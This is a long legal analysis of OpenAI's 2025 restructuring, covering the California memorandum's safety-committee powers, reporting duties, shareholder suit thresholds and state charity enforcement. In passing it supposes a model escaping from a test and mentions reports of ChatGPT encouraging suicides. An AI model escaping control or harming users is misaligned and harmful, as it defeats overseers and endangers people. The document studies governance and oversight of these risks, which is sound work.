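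Whitmer thought the four were a reasonable choice, but he worried that they might have to do the job as volunteers without staff, which he called "a big failure mode". The memorandum does not require the committee to have its own staff. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's powers, but paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period and gives the attorney general no right to refuse the change.

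### Resources, directors and training

Paragraph 13 requires OpenAI Group to provide, without charge, the research, models, services and employees that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

Whitmer pointed out that the committee could use this to borrow engineers and computing power for its own checks, which would help its four part-time directors. But a borrowed engineer would be reviewing the work of colleagues and managers she would soon rejoin, so she would be a poor substitute for independent staff.

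Paragraph 14 gives OpenAI one year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Paragraph 16 requires conflict-of-interest policies and board committees for audit, pay and nominations made up only of independent directors, which excludes the chief executive, Sam Altman, from those committees.

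OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members are independent. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an analysis from the day of the deal, pointed to four of the eight directors, Altman and three whose businesses buy from OpenAI or could gain from its commercial success. On a strict reading of paragraph 15, those four would not count as independent, and the company would have lacked an independent majority on its first day. The board concluded that it had one, and the attorneys general apparently accepted that.

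Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The training is meant to remind them that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. It is delivered by outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, who works for the company the Foundation is supposed to control.

### Reports, meetings and notice

At least once a year, OpenAI Group must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This improves on section 366, which requires a statement only every two years and only to stockholders. But paragraph 17 does not specify what the report must contain. OpenAI could fill it with medical breakthroughs and charitable grants and leave out every decision to release a model.

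The attorneys general can ask for more in private. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year. Senior people from the company must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations before these meetings. Whitmer sees the schedule as a minimum, because OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more meetings.

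Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's charter
- the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or any other material reduction in its Class N rights
- the relocation of either headquarters out of California

A notice must include all the material facts, and the 21 days do not start until it does. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposed change and bill the Foundation, which is a charity, even when the company wanted the change.

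The notice gives the state time to act but no power to approve or reject the change. If the attorney general objected to a merger, he would have three weeks to prepare a lawsuit or persuade the Foundation to refuse its consent.

The list may also fail to cover deletion of the mission-only clause. Deleting it would leave the mission itself unchanged and would not obviously reduce the rights of the Class N shares, so OpenAI could argue that it owed California no notice. The deletion would still contradict paragraph 8, but the state might learn of it only afterwards.

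### Which breaches would be easy to show?

Some of these commitments are specific enough that anyone with the right document could check whether OpenAI had kept them, while others depend almost entirely on judgment.

| Commitment | What would show a breach | Room for argument |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days' notice of major changes (paragraph 19) | The dates of the complete notice and of the Foundation's consent | Very little |
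| A second Foundation-only director within a year (14) | The two lists of directors in late October 2026 | Very little |
| The Foundation's approval of certain changes (7) | A new charter or share class without written approval | Little |
| A yearly public report (17) | No report | Little about whether a report exists, a lot about whether it demonstrates progress |
| A majority of independent directors (15) | A director's business ties to OpenAI | A lot, because the company's board decides who is independent |
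| Considering only the mission on safety (8) | Minutes or messages that give investors' returns as a reason | A lot, because revenue may also serve the mission |
| Measures to reduce risks to teenagers (12) | Perhaps only the absence of any measures | Almost unlimited |

Most of the precise commitments are about procedure, and the vague ones are closer to the harm that people fear. But if the Safety and Security Committee ordered a halt to a release and OpenAI Group went ahead anyway, the breach would be hard to deny. The memorandum never specifies, though, when the committee must order a halt.

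The commitment on teenagers is, surprisingly, the weakest. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. According to Obsolete, they wrote that safe deployment was part of OpenAI's charitable mission and "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". A month later, in paragraph 12, OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The paragraph sets no age limit, no test that a product must pass and no target for reducing harm. On a literal reading, OpenAI could comply by keeping a few parental controls, even if they worked poorly.

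### What the conditions leave out

The memorandum sets no fixed penalties for OpenAI missing a deadline or ignoring the committee. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the remedy would depend on what the state asked for and what the court was willing to order.

OpenAI has no specific duty to report safety incidents to either state. The closest requirement is to provide timely information before the regular meetings. If a model escaped from a test the day after a quarterly meeting, OpenAI could argue that it did not need to report the escape for nearly three months, unless the attorney general's office asked sooner.

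There is no outside monitor either. In some settlements with companies, an independent expert checks compliance and reports to the government. The experts in paragraph 20 can review only the transactions that require 21 days' notice, and they have no mandate to examine how OpenAI tests its models. Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would at least require the committee to record its reasons for each important safety decision, but the memorandum does not do so.

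Finally, neither state gave OpenAI's employees a way to report a breach. The memorandum provides no contact or procedure for reporting one, and no promise that OpenAI will not retaliate. An engineer who saw her managers hide test results from the committee would have to rely on general whistleblower law. This is a serious omission because the safety terms are the hardest to check from outside, and an employee may be the only person who knows about a breach.

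### The case for the deal and the case against it

The attorneys general could cite how far OpenAI had moved from its December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have had no more influence over the business than any other minority stockholder. In his statement on the deal, California Attorney General Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets were used properly, that safety was prioritized and that OpenAI stayed in California.

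Jennings had similar aims. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted the safety mission to come before profit, the nonprofit to stay in control, and the nonprofit to get fair treatment in money and access to technology. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. After announcing the deal, Jennings told reporters that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Senator Chris Coons of Delaware was "thrilled", according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), and praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company flexible enough to compete.

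Some critics thought the states should have refused the deal altogether. The advocacy group Public Citizen had urged them to, and its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. After the deal, Public Citizen's co-president Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It perhaps came closest in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive and took him back within days.

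Weissman's argument is about how the directors behave, so new legal powers do not answer it, but they do change what outsiders can demand. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had broad control but seldom seemed to use it. Its powers are now narrower, and the two attorneys general have set out in writing how they expect it to use them. Not For Private Gain suggested that this could mean more oversight in practice, despite the loss of formal control.

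That group found the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Whitmer explained that he considered the deal certainly better than the December 2024 proposal and arguably better than how OpenAI had actually been operating, but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

He most regretted that neither attorney general insisted on keeping OpenAI's earlier arrangement for AGI. OpenAI had promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover it. OpenAI Group can now sell AGI as it would any other product, and Microsoft has rights to the technology until 2032. The committee could still block an unsafe release, but it would have no clear basis for objecting to a safe one because it mostly enriched investors.

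Other critics focused on money. Ending the caps on investors' returns could cost the nonprofit trillions of dollars if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it hopes for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought OpenAI might have given up more of the public's money than any charity ever had. Those judgments depend on how valuable OpenAI becomes and on a warrant whose terms OpenAI had not fully disclosed.

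Obsolete offered a political explanation for the states' decision. Legal experts had told the journalist who writes it that OpenAI needed to prove the restructuring would advance its mission. But Bonta and Jennings are elected officials, and OpenAI executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. On the day of the deal, Altman wrote that he had assured Bonta OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The memorandum gives some evidence that jobs mattered in the negotiation. Six of its nine opening recitals are about OpenAI's ties and benefits to California, and none mentions safety.

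That does not show that the states traded safety terms for jobs. A lawsuit could have taken years, with an uncertain result, and the mission-only clause was more than some former OpenAI employees had expected. One of them, Todor Markov, pointed out that the Foundation's directors still owe duties to the mission even if they also sit on the company's board, which gives the attorneys general a continuing reason to intervene.

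### Did OpenAI drop the word "safely"?

In early 2026 critics also complained that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its mission when it restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, had noticed the change in the nonprofit's annual tax form. He took it as a sign that profits now ranked above safety.

The form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, contains a single sentence that does not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reviewed all the forms and reported that every earlier one had contained the word "safely". However, the texts in the article show that word only in the forms for 2022 and 2023, which describe AI that "safely benefits humanity". The forms for 2016 to 2021 mention building or deploying "safe AI technology". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the forms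 and also noticed that the 2024 form dropped the mention of safety.

A charity's certificate of incorporation sets its mission, which its tax form only describes. The nonprofit's 2020 certificate, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, already gave its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". The next sentence adds that the corporation "may also" support efforts "to safely develop and distribute such technology". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted the main purpose in the same words in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. Paragraph 3 of the memorandum kept the certificate's version in place.

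OpenAI removed safety from its description of itself on the tax form, but safety remained part of the Foundation's legal purpose after the restructuring. The company explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

The Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint the company's whole board. Ebrahim overlooked these shares when also claiming, in The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026), that the Foundation's 26% stake meant it had given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

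Ebrahim's more general worry, that it will be difficult to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it, is harder to dismiss. The Foundation's certificate permits work on safe development but does not require it. Jennings did describe the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI, and the mission-only clause expressly applies to safety issues. But a court reviewing a board's decision under that clause would still have to judge it against the words "benefits all of humanity", which are about as vague as the corporate purposes that Fisch and Solomon thought too imprecise to matter legally.

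## Which shareholders can sue over a neglected mission?

Section 367 lets stockholders sue over the balancing requirement only if together they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. At a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than the 2% stake.

Under the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), holders of 2% "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", so a smaller holder could argue that she was still free to sue in her own name over an injury to herself. The rule in the current Delaware Code covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", which removes that argument.

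### What 2% of OpenAI costs

At the restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth roughly $130 billion, which implies a company worth about $500 billion. Microsoft's 27%, which Fortune put at $135 billion, gives the same total. A 2% holding was therefore worth about $10 billion.

It has since become more expensive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that that round closed at the start of April. OpenAI then sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it now wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by early November, according to reports relayed in HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round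 Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

| Situation | Value of OpenAI Group | Smallest stake that meets section 367 |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring, October 2025 | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Funding round reported in April 2026 | $852 billion | $17 billion |
| Target of the round still open in December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion |
| After a listing at the same value | $1.25 trillion | $2 million |

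The amount in the last row is 12,500 times smaller than the one above it. For any listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is less than 2% of the company's value, so the 2% test only matters for very small listed companies.

Suppose some OpenAI engineers each own $5 million of stock. If the company is worth $1.25 trillion, 5,000 of them would have to sue together to meet the threshold while it is private. After a listing, any one of them would meet it alone, and ten colleagues with $200,000 each would meet it together.

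OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. Anthropic has already listed, so $2 million of its stock is enough to sue.

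A listing could also change the terms that can be enforced, because companies often adopt a new charter when they go public. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the contractual rights of its Safety and Security Committee would survive the offering.

### Who could sue now, and would they want to?

The best available figures for OpenAI's largest shareholders come from a table that appeared online in April 2026. LongPort's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* reports that the table lists Microsoft with 26.79%, the Foundation with 25.8%, SoftBank with 11.66%, Amazon with 4.66% and Nvidia with 3.47%. The table is probably not an official record, since MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, noted that it appears to be a reconstruction from public filings and secondary-market data.

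The two largest figures look out of date because they are almost the same as at the restructuring, although the $122 billion round amounted to about 14% of the company. If all of that money bought newly issued shares, the Foundation's 26% would have shrunk to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. That is closer to the value of over $180 billion given in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*.

On either set of numbers, Microsoft, the Foundation, SoftBank and Nvidia are well above 2%. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The other $15 billion would buy only about 1.8% at the April valuation, so Amazon might need another plaintiff to join it.

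Most of these companies also sell to OpenAI. Under the restructuring deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and it has committed to using large amounts of Nvidia's computing hardware. If a lawsuit slowed the development of new models, Microsoft and Nvidia could lose sales, and their OpenAI shares could lose value. They would have more reason to sue after a safety disaster had already damaged their investment.

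Large financial investors can also fail to enforce a company's mission. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs owned more than enough MPower stock to sue over its treatment of students, but they challenged only the rescue deal's cost to stockholders.

The Foundation is the only large shareholder whose purpose is the mission, but the nine Foundation directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board would have to approve a lawsuit against themselves. It also has quicker ways to act, such as replacing the company's directors or ordering a halt to a release. A lawsuit would be more useful if the company ignored such an order, or if a new Foundation board wanted to recover money from former directors.

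That leaves employees, who may care about safety and are likely to know when a board has ignored it. They would find it nearly impossible to pool $25 billion of stock. After a listing, the amount of stock required would no longer be the obstacle, but they would still have to sue the people who run their company.

### The ordinary hurdles

Section 367's requirements apply on top of the usual rules for derivative suits. Under section 327, a plaintiff must have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. A safety campaigner who read about a reckless release and then bought $2 million of shares could not sue over that release. Plaintiffs must also normally keep their stock throughout the case, so a merger that cancels their shares can end it.

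The demand rule is usually a bigger obstacle. Before bringing a derivative suit, the stockholder must ask the board to pursue the claim itself, and a court will usually respect a refusal. She can skip this step only with specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they profited personally from the decision or face a substantial likelihood of liability.

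The rules for public benefit corporations make those facts harder to find. Directors without a conflict will rarely owe damages for failing to balance, so the suit poses little financial risk to them. A court is therefore likely to trust them to decide whether the company should bring it.

OpenAI's board may be more vulnerable than most. Not For Private Gain reported that a majority of the directors had business ties to OpenAI or held interests in the AI sector. A plaintiff would have to connect those interests to the decision being challenged. A director whose company buys OpenAI's models might be biased about releasing a model that would improve that company's products, but probably not about where to test the model.

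A stockholder can avoid the 2% rule by alleging instead that the board failed to oversee the company. Delaware directors act in bad faith if they make no effort to monitor the central risks of the business, or if they knowingly ignore warnings of illegal conduct. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

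A shareholder with only one share can bring an oversight claim, because the claim does not depend on the balancing requirement. The claim would be useful against an AI company's board that received no safety reports. It would be of little use against a board that read the reports and chose to release the model anyway, unless the release was illegal.

### Getting the evidence

A stockholder needs no minimum stake to inspect a company's records, but Section 220 requires a proper purpose. A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must give a credible reason to suspect it. The *Drakes Landing* plaintiffs hurt their case by not using this right, and the law firm Akerman advises companies to keep pointing out the same omission in future suits.

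Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025. The amended section lists the records a stockholder can normally get, including:

- the charter and bylaws
- minutes of board and committee meetings
- materials the board or a committee received in connection with its decisions
- annual financial statements for the previous three years
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

The stockholder must describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent record. Otherwise, a stockholder who wants records outside the list must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

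It is therefore difficult for stockholders to obtain emails and chat messages. In June 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the advertising company The Trade Desk did not have to give directors' emails and other informal communications to a stockholder, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*.

This is a serious problem for anyone investigating a safety decision. The board's materials would show whether directors received a safety team's request for more testing. If a manager blocked the request before it reached the directors, the best evidence might be a message between two engineers. A stockholder would probably not see that message before suing. An employee might already have read it at work, but using it in a lawsuit could break her confidentiality agreement.

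### What a court could order

Damages are a poor remedy for a neglected mission, even where the charter does not protect directors from them, because damages in a derivative suit depend on what the corporation lost. A dangerous release that earned $50 million has not obviously cost the corporation anything, at least until someone is hurt and the company has to pay.

An injunction could stop a release, but to get one before trial the plaintiff would have to show that she was likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. No Delaware court has decided whether harm to people outside the company counts. The company could argue that it doesn't, because the plaintiff's claim belongs to the company. She could answer that a public benefit corporation exists partly to protect those people.

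If the shareholder won at trial, the judge would be more likely to send the decision back to the board, with instructions to consider the safety team's evidence, than to decide how much testing a model needs. The directors could then still release the model.

A court can also remove a director under section 225(c), but only after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment for disloyalty. Even then, it must find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company. For someone worried about safety, the most valuable result might be a delay while the court considers the case.

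### Does the 2% rule cover the mission-only clause?

Section 367 applies to suits "to enforce the balancing requirement of § 365(a)". A suit to enforce OpenAI Group's mission-only clause would rest on the company's charter instead. If section 367 does not cover that suit, the owner of a single share might be able to sue before the company lists its shares. No court has decided this question.

The wording of section 367 favors small stockholders. When Delaware rewrote the section in 2020, it extended the minimum-stake rule to every type of lawsuit but still named only the balancing requirement. The charter clause is nearly the opposite of that requirement. It forbids directors to weigh stockholders' returns in safety decisions, so a plaintiff enforcing it would accuse them of balancing when they should not have. Under section 361, ordinary corporate law applies to a public benefit corporation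 unless the special rules provide otherwise, and ordinary law sets no minimum stake for a suit over a breach of the charter.

OpenAI could respond that courts look at the substance of a claim. A complaint that directors gave investors too much weight and the public too little is a complaint about balancing, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Delaware set a minimum stake to stop holders of tiny stakes from suing over every disputed decision about the mission. At an AI company, safety decisions are among the most likely to provoke such suits, so exempting those suits from the minimum would defeat much of its purpose.

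The answer may depend on how the Foundation defends the clause in a different dispute. If an investor argued that the clause conflicted with section 365(a), the Foundation could reply that OpenAI has chosen to balance interests in safety matters by considering only the mission. That might save the clause, but it would make a suit to enforce the clause look like a suit to enforce balancing, which section 367 governs. The Foundation could avoid this by relying on section 141(a) instead and treating the clause as a separate rule, to which section 367 is less relevant.

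I find the textual argument stronger, but a stockholder who won it would still face the other obstacles. Her claim would probably be derivative, so the demand rule would apply. She could sue in her own name by treating the charter as a contract, but she would then need an injury of her own, and the clause protects the public at the expense of stockholders' profits.

The directors might also keep the safe harbor. Section 365(b) covers any decision "implicating" the balancing requirement, which is broader than the wording of section 367. A court could let a small stockholder sue because her suit does not enforce the balancing requirement, then dismiss the suit because the board's decision still implicated it.

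### How other states handle these suits

Many states based their benefit corporation laws on a model statute promoted by B Lab. The model creates a "benefit enforcement proceeding", the only kind of lawsuit in which anyone can claim that the company failed to pursue its public benefit or that its directors breached their duties under the statute. The company itself can bring one, and so can:

- holders of at least 2% of a class of shares
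- any director
- owners of at least 5% of a parent company
- anyone else named in the articles or bylaws

Under the right given to directors, a single director of an AI company who was outvoted on a dangerous release could go to court without owning any stock. The founders could also give the right to a safety organization by naming it in the articles. Section 367 has no similar option, although a Delaware company could sign a separate contract with such a group.

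Delaware is more generous than the model to small investors in listed companies, because the model has no $2 million alternative to its 2% threshold. Under the model, shareholders of a company worth $1.25 trillion would still need a $25 billion stake to sue after a listing. California's version lets any shareholder sue. Under both the model and the California statute, the company owes no damages for failing to create a public benefit, so the plaintiff would mainly be seeking a court order.

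These rights are largely untested. No court appears to have enforced a company's stated public benefit at a stockholder's request in a published decision, though a dispute that settled early might leave no public record.

The lawsuits over AI safety in autumn 2026 relied on laws that do not require plaintiffs to own shares. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI under unfair competition and nuisance law. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, under the unfair competition law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

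## Who can take OpenAI to court for breaking the 2025 conditions?

A state attorney general can sue OpenAI without owning shares in it. California's attorney general can sue over the 2025 conditions under the California memorandum, if it is a contract, and separately under the state's charity law, which covered OpenAI's nonprofit long before the memorandum existed.

### Is the California memorandum a contract?

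A contract needs an exchange, and the memorandum contains one. OpenAI agreed to a list of changes, and in paragraph 22 the California Attorney General agreed that he "shall not object" to the restructuring. Several other terms would make little sense in a document without legal force. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accept, and paragraph 27 prevents either side from ending the agreement without the other's written consent. No court has ruled on the memorandum's status, but OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that it was only a statement of intentions.

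OpenAI would do better to argue about particular paragraphs. The commitments appear under the heading "Representations". In contract law, a representation is a statement that something is true, while a promise commits someone to future conduct. California might be able to cancel its side of the deal if a representation was false when OpenAI made it, but a later change of plan does not make a true representation false.

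Most of the 21 commitments avoid this problem because they state what OpenAI "will" do. The mission-only clause is more exposed because paragraph 8 states, in the present tense, that OpenAI Group's charter "contains" it. If OpenAI deleted the clause in 2028, it could argue that paragraph 8 accurately described the charter in October 2025 and promised nothing about later years. It could add that the drafters knew how to write a lasting commitment, because paragraph 11 states that the safety committee "has and will continue to have" its powers.

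California could respond that the words "It is therefore agreed" appear directly under the heading. It could also point to the termination rule in paragraph 27, which would be unnecessary if the document only stated facts about a single day. California probably has the better argument, but the drafters could have settled the matter by adding four words to paragraph 8.

Directors might also claim that their duty to the mission overrides a promise to the state. Paragraph 1, on keeping the headquarters in California, makes an exception for the directors' duties under Delaware law. None of the other 20 commitments has that exception, which suggests neither side intended one there.

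Paragraph 25 limits the contract to its written terms, so Altman's assurance that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California is not part of it. Not For Private Gain expects the attorneys general to act if OpenAI fails to meet the "letter or spirit" of its agreements, but a contract claim would cover only breaches of the written terms.

No judge approved the memorandum as a court order, so California would have to sue, prove a breach and win an order before OpenAI could be in contempt of court for breaking a term. Bonta entered into the memorandum on behalf of the people of California, so his successors can enforce it. One of them could also agree with the Foundation to terminate it without involving a judge, and the memorandum does not require them to tell the public.

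### Could California reopen the restructuring?

California's promise not to object depends, under paragraphs 22 and 28, on the information OpenAI supplied, including information that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had hidden a valuation showing that the nonprofit deserved a much larger stake, California could argue that its promise no longer applied and challenge the restructuring itself.

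Another condition is that OpenAI's business undergoes no "material change" that would require it to update that information. Paragraph 22 gives no end date, but OpenAI would surely argue that the condition expired when the deal closed, because otherwise almost any major product could reopen the deal.

Even if someone proved a serious omission, a court would hesitate to undo the restructuring, because investors have since committed $122 billion in a single funding round. A judge would more likely give the Foundation extra shares or stronger rights.

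### Does the memorandum bind OpenAI Group?

The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the Foundation "together with its subsidiaries", but it defines the parties as only the Foundation and the attorney general. Paragraph 23 applies the terms only to the parties. OpenAI Group probably could not have signed, because its certificate of incorporation is dated 28 October, a day later than the memorandum.

If OpenAI Group failed to publish its yearly report, California would therefore sue the Foundation for not delivering what it promised. The Foundation could not plausibly claim that it was unable to make the company publish, because it appoints the company's whole board. A judge could order it to use its powers. California might also argue that OpenAI Group took on the commitments by accepting the benefits of the restructuring, but it would be better not to depend on that argument.

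Enforcing an order to halt a release would be more complicated. If the company released a model that the committee had blocked, the Foundation would have the direct claim under its contract with the company. If the Foundation's board did nothing, California would have to show that the board had neglected its duty to protect one of the charity's most valuable rights.

### What a judge might order

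Damages would be almost useless to California, because the state loses no measurable sum when OpenAI publishes a report late. The state would instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. Courts grant such orders when the terms are clear enough for a judge to tell whether a party has complied, and they avoid orders they would have to supervise for years.

A judge could easily order OpenAI to publish a report or appoint a director. But it would be hard to turn the promise to "continue to undertake measures" for teenagers into an order clear enough that a court could tell whether OpenAI had disobeyed it.

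Safety decisions are harder still to challenge, because the memorandum lets the committee halt a release but does not require it to. A claim that the committee should have acted would have to rest on its members' duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release "for commercial reasons".

Suppose the committee approves a model before the safety team has finished testing whether it can break into computer networks. If messages show that members feared disrupting a funding round, California could accuse them of disloyalty to the mission. A judge might suspend the release and send the decision back to members without that conflict. But if the members had studied the partial results, questioned the team and honestly judged the risk acceptable, a judge would be very unlikely to overrule them.

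### California's powers over charities

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 and following) would still apply to the Foundation if both sides terminated the memorandum.

The attorney general's most useful power may be the power to investigate. Section 12588 of the California Government Code lets him examine a charity's transactions and relationships to find out whether it is carrying out its purposes. He can require any "corporation, or other person" to give information under oath and produce documents, which is broad enough to cover OpenAI Group and its engineers as well as the Foundation. He does not have to wait for a quarterly meeting and, unlike a stockholder, is not largely limited to documents that reached the board. OpenAI could still object that a demand about a technical test had too little to do with the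 charity, although the Foundation's own committee oversees such tests.

If he finds a violation, section 12591.1 of the California Government Code allows a court to:

- issue a temporary or permanent injunction
- appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of assets for the court
- order restitution or an accounting of money
- grant other relief needed "to ensure the due application of charitable funds"

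The last item suggests that legislators mainly had in mind charities that lose or misuse money. To obtain a safety order, California would probably have to treat the Foundation's control over the company as a charitable asset. It could reasonably argue this, because the Class N shares are property that the Foundation holds for its mission, and a board that never used them to restrain a reckless company would be wasting them. No court has yet considered this argument.

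The fines are tiny for an organization of OpenAI's size. The attorney general can impose up to $1,000 for each violation of the act or its regulations, plus $100 a day if the charity does not correct it after notice. A violation that continued for a year would cost about $37,000, while the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group is worth over $180 billion. Someone who violates the act with intent to deceive or defraud can owe up to $10,000. A breach of the memorandum leads to these fines only if it also violates the act or its regulations.

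The attorney general can also issue a cease-and-desist order without going to court first, for example if a charity refuses to hand over records it must disclose. He can suspend or revoke the Foundation's charity registration. This is a bigger threat than the fines, but carrying it out could disrupt the Foundation's grants while leaving OpenAI Group free to sell its products.

Legal costs give OpenAI another reason to take a suit seriously. Section 12598 of the California Government Code entitles the attorney general to recover reasonable fees and expenses, including the cost of experts, from the defendants in a charity case. The court decides how to divide these costs between the charity and any individual defendants. If the suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith, the court can make the state pay the charity's costs.

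Under section 12596 of the California Government Code, the attorney general also has up to ten years after a claim arises to sue a charity or its directors, compared with the four years normally allowed for breach of a written contract. The ten-year period also covers claims against anyone who aids or abets a violation of the act, so California might be able to sue OpenAI Group on that basis if the company had helped the Foundation's directors break the law.

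Section 12598 lists unfair competition law among the laws the attorney general can use against charities, and that law also applies to businesses. The California Attorney General sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group under it and under nuisance law in November 2026. The caption of the complaint cites neither the memorandum nor the charity act.

#### Can California apply its own law to a Delaware nonprofit?

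Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts usually apply the law of the state where a corporation was formed to disputes about how its directors run it. OpenAI could use this doctrine against a California claim because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) referred to the "purported inapplicability of the internal affairs doctrine", which suggests it had not conceded that the doctrine doesn't apply.

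The memorandum resolves only part of this question. OpenAI accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco court for disputes under the agreement, but under paragraph 5, Delaware law governs the Foundation directors' duties. A California judge might therefore enforce the agreement while applying Delaware law to decide whether the directors had been loyal.

A federal judge has already rejected the broader objection in Elon Musk's lawsuit. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026) applied a California charity statute to the OpenAI nonprofit because the nonprofit had built up its assets, based its main activities and allegedly broken its duties in California.

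### What Delaware can do

The Delaware statement is harder to classify, and it is unclear whether a court would let Jennings sue to enforce its commitments as if they were contract terms.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings would have a respectable argument that OpenAI's commitments form a contract. The Delaware Department of Justice described them as "a condition to issuing" its statement of no objection, which resembles an exchange of promises. Jennings could also use promissory estoppel, a rule under which a court may enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it. She let the restructuring go ahead in reliance on what OpenAI had told her. OpenAI could answer that she had announced a decision about one transaction and made no bargain about the company's future conduct.

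Even if neither theory worked, Jennings could use the commitments in a suit over the Foundation directors' duty of loyalty, as evidence that the board knew what protecting the mission required. Directors who had accepted a safety committee with a veto would struggle to explain why they later ignored it.

Her authority to bring such a suit comes mostly from court decisions. The corporation law gives her office only scattered roles in charities' affairs. For example, under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter, anyone who petitions to end certain two-party joint ventures must send her a copy of the petition within a week if the venture is a charity.

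Delaware case law has long been fairly clear about the attorney general's role in charity cases. The Supreme Court of Delaware said in *Trustees of the New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952) that the attorney general is usually a necessary party in any suit about the existence or administration of a charitable trust. An April 2026 Court of Chancery decision (Delaware Courts, 2026) refers to the office's "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect charities' beneficiaries. In that case the attorney general objected only to the date on which a small foundation's sole director had taken office, so the court will hear her on quite minor governance questions.

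The Delaware Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* is closer to a dispute over OpenAI's boards. Three siblings accused their brother of using his position at a family foundation to further his own business interests, and the attorney general joined the litigation. The court judged the foundation's directors by the rules for corporate directors, which are more forgiving than those for trustees. Jennings could therefore challenge Foundation directors who favored the company's profits, but the court would give them the usual deference if they had simply made a poor decision about a model.

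#### Revoking a charter

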